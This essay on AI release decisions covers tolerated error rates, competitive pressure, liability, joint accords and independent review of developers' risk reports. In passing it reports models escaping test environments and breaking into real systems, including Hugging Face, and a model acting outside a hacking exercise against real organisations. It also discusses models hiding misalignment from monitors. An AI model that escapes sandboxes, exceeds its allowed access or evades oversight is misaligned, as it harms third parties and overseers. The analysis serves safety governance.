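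A rival that has released a dangerous model differs from one that merely has a lax gate. Suppose two developers each have an unsafe model, and the rival's chance of releasing its model, α, is 10%. If the other developer cuts its own α from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the models gets out falls by 0.8 percentage points, from 10.9% to 10.1%. Without the rival, the same step would reduce the risk by 0.9 points, so the rival's lax gate barely reduces the benefit of caution. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is therefore the most important of its conditions, and Google's framework would be better with an equivalent.

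Small adjustments can also accumulate. If ten developers in turn each raise total risk by 10% because they don't consider the increase meaningful, the total ends up 2.6 times as high. A promise to stay stricter than the laxest rival doesn't prevent this, because the rival's standard can keep falling. Williams and colleagues say it is hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

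Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments when it rewrote the policy, and that some now put no value on any laboratory's safety promises. Even if Anthropic's reasons were good, this loss of trust is harmful, because a developer that wants rivals to match its promises conditionally needs them to believe it will keep its own.

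### Would a lone cautious developer only hand over the frontier?

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow development without regulators.

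The argument has some force. If a developer with an α of 1% withdraws from the frontier and a rival with an α of 10% takes its place, an unsafe frontier model becomes ten times as likely to be released. The cautious developer also loses its influence over customers, researchers and lawmakers. The public would be better off if it stayed, even if it had to raise its α to 3% to do so.

But the argument justifies relaxing only as far as the developer needs to stay competitive. A developer that relaxed all the way to 10% would protect nobody. The argument also holds only if the developer is more careful than its rivals, and any developer can believe that it is. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and that competitive pressure makes this worse.

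The argument against restraint by one company also applies better to a long pause than to a refusal to release one model. A developer that holds back one model for six weeks may lose some customers, but it is unlikely to lose its place at the frontier. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the joint pace, its rivals slow down part of the way too, although this depends on how the labs divide the prize. The industry therefore gets some of the safety that a common rule would bring. On this evidence, restraint by one company is much less effective than restraint by all, but it still achieves something.

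### What developers have done under pressure

Competition has changed what developers promise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. OpenAI and Google wrote their frameworks to take rivals' behaviour into account.

There is less evidence that competition has made testing worse. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work at OpenAI, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

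Both accounts could be right. A computer can run 299 prompts in minutes, so a shorter schedule doesn't have to raise α for that kind of test. Skilled attackers need more time. In the earlier example of a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models, a single campaign would miss an unsafe model 10% of the time, while three independent campaigns would all miss it 0.1% of the time. A developer with time for only one campaign would therefore have an error rate 100 times as high as a developer with time for three. Whether this happened at OpenAI depends on which tests it shortened, which can't be determined from the reports of shorter reviews.

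The strongest evidence on the other side is OpenAI's announcement on August 18, 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It wanted time to strengthen its monitoring and security after its models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety.

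OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1. The company gave those dates in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These pauses concerned training, so they don't show the error rate of OpenAI's release gate. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause. An escaped model can damage the company's own systems, and the *Preparedness Framework* had already committed it to halting development at the Critical level. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition for staff pushed OpenAI to pause despite competition for customers.

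Two other OpenAI decisions bear more directly on release. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra on August 7, a White House official said the company had volunteered its "plans to delay the release", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was therefore still willing to withhold a model while it faced strong rivals and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

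Anthropic, the company's main rival, did not join the August pause. Days earlier, it had said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Its decision fits the theory that rivals respond only weakly to one company's restraint, but it could also mean that Anthropic had better safeguards. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models behave as intended.

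Nobody outside the companies has measured an error rate before and after competition intensified, so the claim that competition has raised α at any particular company is an inference. It follows from the incentives and has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human participants into a simplified race and links unsafe choices to falling behind. If real developers behave the same way, the release decisions to watch are those at a company that has just lost its lead.

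### Common floors

A rule that binds every developer removes the fear of losing customers to a rival with a lower standard. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that independent bodies should help set such thresholds, with margins of safety, and that plans for a model that approaches a threshold must include refusing to release it. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that third parties should probably decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Proposals for a federal minimum in the United States would partly meet these aims.

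A regulator that wants to limit the industry's total risk has to divide that limit among developers. If T is the highest acceptable chance that at least one of n unsafe models is released, each developer's chance of approving an unsafe model, α, can be at most about T/n when errors are independent and T is small. The limit per developer therefore has to fall as more companies reach the frontier.

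A floor could reduce the risk of an unsafe release even if foreign developers ignored it, as critics often argue they would. Suppose ten developers each have an α of 5%, so that the chance of at least one unsafe release is 40%. If a floor brought eight of them down to 0.1% and the other two ignored it, the chance would fall by three-quarters, to about 10%. Nearly all of the remaining risk would come from those two.

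A minimum testing requirement wouldn't necessarily slow the race. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The common rule on pace cuts it to 4.1%. This large difference depends on the scenario's assumption that safety knowledge builds up as time passes.

### Liability

Making developers pay for more of the harm they cause raises their loss ratio. In the example with close rivals, a developer that had to pay for all the damage would have an L of 100 instead of 2, and its preferred α would fall from 16% to 1.1%.

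That is a large improvement, but it is still ten times society's 0.11%. Liability corrects what the developer loses from a false approval, but not the other half of the ratio, where the developer counts sales that move to a rival as if society had lost them. So even perfect liability would leave α too high in a competitive market, and actual liability is limited to what a company can pay.

Liability may be more useful against the clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards in response to rivals. Williams and colleagues note that a company that recognises a risk, adopts a safeguard and then weakens it because of a competitor will find it hard to call the harm unforeseeable. If the company argues that the harm would have happened anyway, they compare it to an asbestos mine arguing that its workers would have fallen ill from exposure at other mines. Some courts would hold each mine responsible,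 even though no single mine could have prevented the illness.

### Joint commitments

Developers can also make joint commitments. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop models. Gan concludes that the audits could lower the risk but that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up.

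Audits can help by making it harder for developers to neglect safety unnoticed. Suppose a developer that ignores safety works 50% faster than an otherwise equal rival, and the two divide the market in proportion to their speed. The faster developer gets 60% of the market instead of the 50% it would have at equal speed. If all its customers would leave if they found out it ignored safety, a one in six chance of discovery would cancel the expected gain, leaving aside the money it saves on safety. A larger speed advantage would require a higher chance of discovery.

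Companies could also make winning matter less by promising in advance to share extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to analyse this kind of promise, called a windfall clause. In that model, if the promise reduced e from 1 to 0.5, the risk with two teams that know nothing about capabilities would fall from 50% to zero. With five teams, it would fall only from 80% to 60%.

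Anthropic's promise to match rivals that have strong protections is a more modest commitment. It could support a high standard if other developers made the same promise, since each would then have a reason to keep its protections strong. But Anthropic will act on this promise only when it has strong evidence about what its competitors are doing, and it expects to lack that evidence often. Such promises would be much easier to rely on if developers published their tests, pass marks and measured error rates.

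## Recording the error rate, checking it and changing it

Publishing an error rate helps outsiders only if they can see how it was chosen. The developer's record should contain the unsafe condition, the tolerated α, the loss ratio and base rate used to set it, the test plan, the person who decides, and the rule for inconclusive results. The developer should complete and date these entries before testing begins, because someone who has seen the results could adjust any of them to get the answer they wanted.

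The record below is invented. It belongs to a fictional company that wants to release a chatbot and is worried about bank fraud.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Public release of Model X, version 3, with filters on, from the company's own computers |
| Unsafe condition | Skilled testers get usable help with bank fraud in 1% or more of attempts |
| Base rate | 10%, because two of the last 20 candidates were over the limit |
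| Loss ratio (L) | 20, from $400 million of net harm against $20 million of lost benefits to users |
| Tolerated α | 4%, the best rate for these costs if tests separate safe and unsafe models by three standard deviations |
| Test plan | 1,200 independent attempts; approve if at most four succeed |
| Calculated rates | α of 0.7% at the limit, or 3.7% with a 3% chance of faulty tests; β of 0.8% for a model with a harm rate of 0.1% |
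| Decider | The head of safety; the board's safety committee can block an approval but can't reverse a refusal |
| Inconclusive result | No release; if a technical fault spoils the test, the company repeats all of it once and reports both runs |
| Dates | Plan fixed on March 2, testing from March 9; the record lapses after six months or any change to the model, tools or filters |

Readers can check the 0.7% in a spreadsheet, since it follows from the limit, the number of attempts and the pass mark. They can also replace any inputs they dispute. A safe model is about 27 times as likely to pass this gate as an unsafe one, so with a 10% base rate, a pass justifies release if L is below about 240. A reader who thinks L is ten times the company's estimate would still accept the decision, but one who puts L at 1,000 would not.

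Reviewers need more access to check other entries. They can regrade a random sample of answers to see whether the graders were lenient, and run the whole test on models known to be unsafe. If the plan has to stay secret, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of it before testing. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and a reviewer who later receives the plan can use it to confirm that nobody has changed the text.

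### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Reviewers of real AI companies have had less to check against. Anthropic's first report on misalignment risk, a pilot released in October 2025, described the existing level of risk but did not try to show that it was below a limit fixed in advance. A reviewer could dispute the description but had no limit to compare it with.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

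Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Several of the other claims depend on this one, because Anthropic treats not having observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is none, and that inference fails if a model can hide its misalignment.

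In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

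Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

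One can consistently accept the conclusion and reject the evidence, because the share of approvals that are wrong depends on the base rate of dangerous models as well as on α. Suppose 2% of models at the current level of ability could cause a catastrophe, and the company's methods would approve 80% of those and every safe model. Only 1.6% of approvals would be wrong. If 40% of the next generation could cause a catastrophe, 35% of approvals under the same methods would be wrong. Low risk due to limited capabilities is therefore a poor reason to trust those methods with a stronger model.

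METR (2026) had made a similar judgement in May, when it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low but found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

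In November, after a review with much more access, METR again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's process missed the crossing, and counting disasters would not have revealed the miss because it caused no visible harm.

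Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is socially close to the companies it reviews, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. The objection about authority is correct, since METR can't stop a release, but it can still expose weak evidence, as it did in May and October.

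In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) suggests a partial answer to the worry about independence. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge the evaluators too, and companies will find it harder to benefit from choosing a friendly one. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, acknowledges that the published investigation was not fully transparent because it left out the prompts and code. She also thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should spend more of their effort on producing new evidence.

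### When the evidence is too sensitive to publish

The November review also shows why a company may not want to publish all its evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, and METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

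In May 2026, four Oxford researchers proposed a general way to handle such evidence in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). They describe an "evidential inversion" in which AI safety researchers often disclose less when a claim matters more, whereas researchers in most of machine learning disclose more. A paper on image recognition usually comes with code and a fixed test set, while a statement that outside testers found a model gave no dangerous help with weapons may come with a paragraph of prose and no protocol.

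Under their proposal, anyone who submits a paper with a safety claim to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would list each claim and the material needed to evaluate it. They would also state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which safeguards running, and what uncertainties remain. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

| Access to the evidence | What the claim can support |
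|---|---|
| Public, with enough detail to rerun the test | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Confidential, for an independent panel that publishes a statement on its adequacy | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| None, even in confidence | Background only, and no conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The last row is the most useful for a release gate. A company could keep its evidence entirely secret, but it could not then use that evidence to justify a release. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of an invented paper that mentions 90 days of use without a serious incident. They would allow the statement as context but not as a reason to release the model.

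They answer the objection about dangerous information by pointing to ethics boards that read patients' records and security teams that examine software flaws before anyone announces them. Both show that a small group of experts can scrutinise material the public does not see. This is a good reply to the worry about weapons, but a less complete one for commercial secrets, because few people are qualified to review them and some of those people have ties to the companies. The proposal would therefore exclude reviewers who had worked with the company in the past five years.

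Vishwarupe and colleagues would start the confidential reviews with at most five papers per conference cycle, and developers usually justify releases in their own reports rather than in conference papers. The tiers would affect a release only if a regulator or a reviewer such as METR also adopted them.

The Federation of American Scientists made a similar proposal in October 2026 for the US government's classified review of new models. The framework for that review remains unpublished. Under the proposal, the Department of Defense would choose federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or parts of MITRE, to assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with cybersecurity experience, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The standards agency NIST would publish the criteria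 for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to a model.

The proposal weakens the argument that classified tests are too sensitive for outside review, because these centres routinely do classified work. The assessors would be less independent of the government than of developers. The NSA, which sets the threshold, is part of the Department of Defense, so the department would both choose the assessors and oversee the agency they assess. Congress could reduce this conflict by having another body choose the assessors.

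Much of the record in the bank fraud example would also be safe to publish. A criminal would learn nothing useful from the loss ratio, the tolerated α or the name of the decider. Only the prompts and some details of the attacks need protection, and a reviewer can examine those in confidence.

### How a rate loosens unnoticed

A company can leave its published α at 4% while making the gate much easier to pass. The table shows four ways this could happen at the fictional company. The middle column gives the chance that a model exactly at the 1% limit would pass, ignoring the allowance for faulty tests. This chance was originally 0.7%.

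| Change | Chance of passing | Sign in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| After eight attempts succeed, the company raises the pass mark from four to eight | 15% | The plan has a later date than the first results, or its hash doesn't match |
| A new definition excludes half of the answers that used to count as harmful | 28% | The grading guide has changed, and nobody has regraded earlier answers under it |
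| The company drops half of the attempts but still allows four successes | 28% | The number of attempts is lower than in the plan or the previous record |
| The company waives the rule for one refused model in ten, regardless of safety | 11% | The same exception recurs without new evidence or an expiry date |

Each change can have an innocent explanation. A test becomes uninformative when every new model scores close to the maximum. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research. Dropping such a test is reasonable if a harder one replaces it. If nothing replaces it, a model that is dangerous only in that area will pass every time, whatever the error rate of the remaining tests.

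Repeated waivers are hard to notice because each one looks minor. After finding damage to the seals in the space shuttle's boosters in 1985, NASA placed a restriction on further launches and then waived it for every flight up to Challenger's last. A safety committee can make repeated waivers easier to notice by giving each one an expiry date and publishing the total number with every new one.

Anthropic's August report includes a useful section on what has changed since the previous report. It lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to coverage dates, redactions and governance. Readers also need to know what difference the changes made, which a company could show by applying the old and new rules to the same test results for one cycle and publishing both verdicts.

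A company can also loosen a standard by adding a second, weaker document while leaving the first in place. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that Anthropic had added, alongside its main policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility. Companies may have good reasons to keep a separate document for legal compliance, but the record for each release should name the document that governs the decision.

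Sometimes the true error rate rises even though nobody has changed a rule. According to the same post on the August report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for 11 months. The company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Comparing policies would not have revealed the gap. To find such failures, a company has to keep testing its safeguards after release with requests they should block.

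### Learning from past releases

A company that has released 20 models without a known false approval still knows little about how often its approvals are wrong. If 14% of them were wrong, it would still have a 5% chance of such a record, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. The 95% upper limit on the share of approvals that are wrong is therefore about 14%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the company would need 299 releases without a known false approval, which would take about 50 years at six releases a year.

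Even the 14% limit is optimistic, because it holds only if every false approval becomes known. If only half do, the limit is about 28%. Successive models from one company also resemble each other, so 20 releases may provide less evidence than 20 independent ones.

The limit provides even less information about α because, as with the government's reviews, a gate that approves every unsafe model could produce the same record if few candidates are unsafe.

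Near-misses provide more data. Suppose a final review catches 90% of the unsafe models that pass the earlier tests, and it has caught three while the company made its 20 releases. About one unsafe model is released for every nine the review catches, so the best estimate is that the 20 releases include a third of an unsafe model. The 95% upper limit on the share of releases that were unsafe is about 4%, compared with 14% from the clean record alone. The company has to know the review's catch rate, which it can estimate by adding known unsafe models to the review queue.

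A count of near-misses can be too low if the search for them is incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering files for METR, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

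Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The four incidents also arose in tests built by the same partner, so the search might miss more incidents of other kinds. A company could measure how often the search detects incidents by planting invented ones among the transcripts.

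Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own tests missed. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Those runs imply a rate between about 10% and 36% under such conditions. Developers can't use them to work out the rate for a product with its safeguards on, but they can add this specific behaviour to later tests.

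Developers can also learn about their error rate from abilities discovered after release. When someone finds a better way to draw out a dangerous ability, the developer should try it on every model it has already approved. If it retests 20 models and three exceed the original limit, its known share of wrong approvals rises from zero to 15%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 38%. The developer should count these as false approvals even if nobody came to harm, because whether a wrongly approved model causes harm depends partly on luck.

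### When evidence justifies a looser rate

The tolerated α depends on the loss ratio and the base rate, so a developer can justify raising it by showing that either has fallen. In the bank fraud example, if banks introduced checks that halved the net harm from a false approval, L would fall from 20 to 10 and the best α would rise from about 4% to about 6%. Halving the base rate to 5% would have nearly the same effect. To show with 95% confidence that the base rate is below 5%, the company would have to examine 59 candidates thoroughly and find none unsafe.

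A strict standard may be keeping the share of unsafe candidates low, as the FDA's diabetes rule may have done. A regulator that wants to loosen the error rate can therefore do so in small steps and keep examining a random sample of candidates at the old standard. If the share of unsafe candidates rises, the regulator can restore the old rate.

Better tests alone are not a reason to raise α. A competitor's release is a reason only if it changes how much harm a false approval would add.

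A developer should be able to tighten its rate immediately, even during testing, because the main harm from doing so by mistake is delay. It should apply a looser rate only to models whose testing has not begun, and only after publishing the old rate, the new one and the evidence for the change. That way, nobody can relax the standard to pass a model that has just failed.
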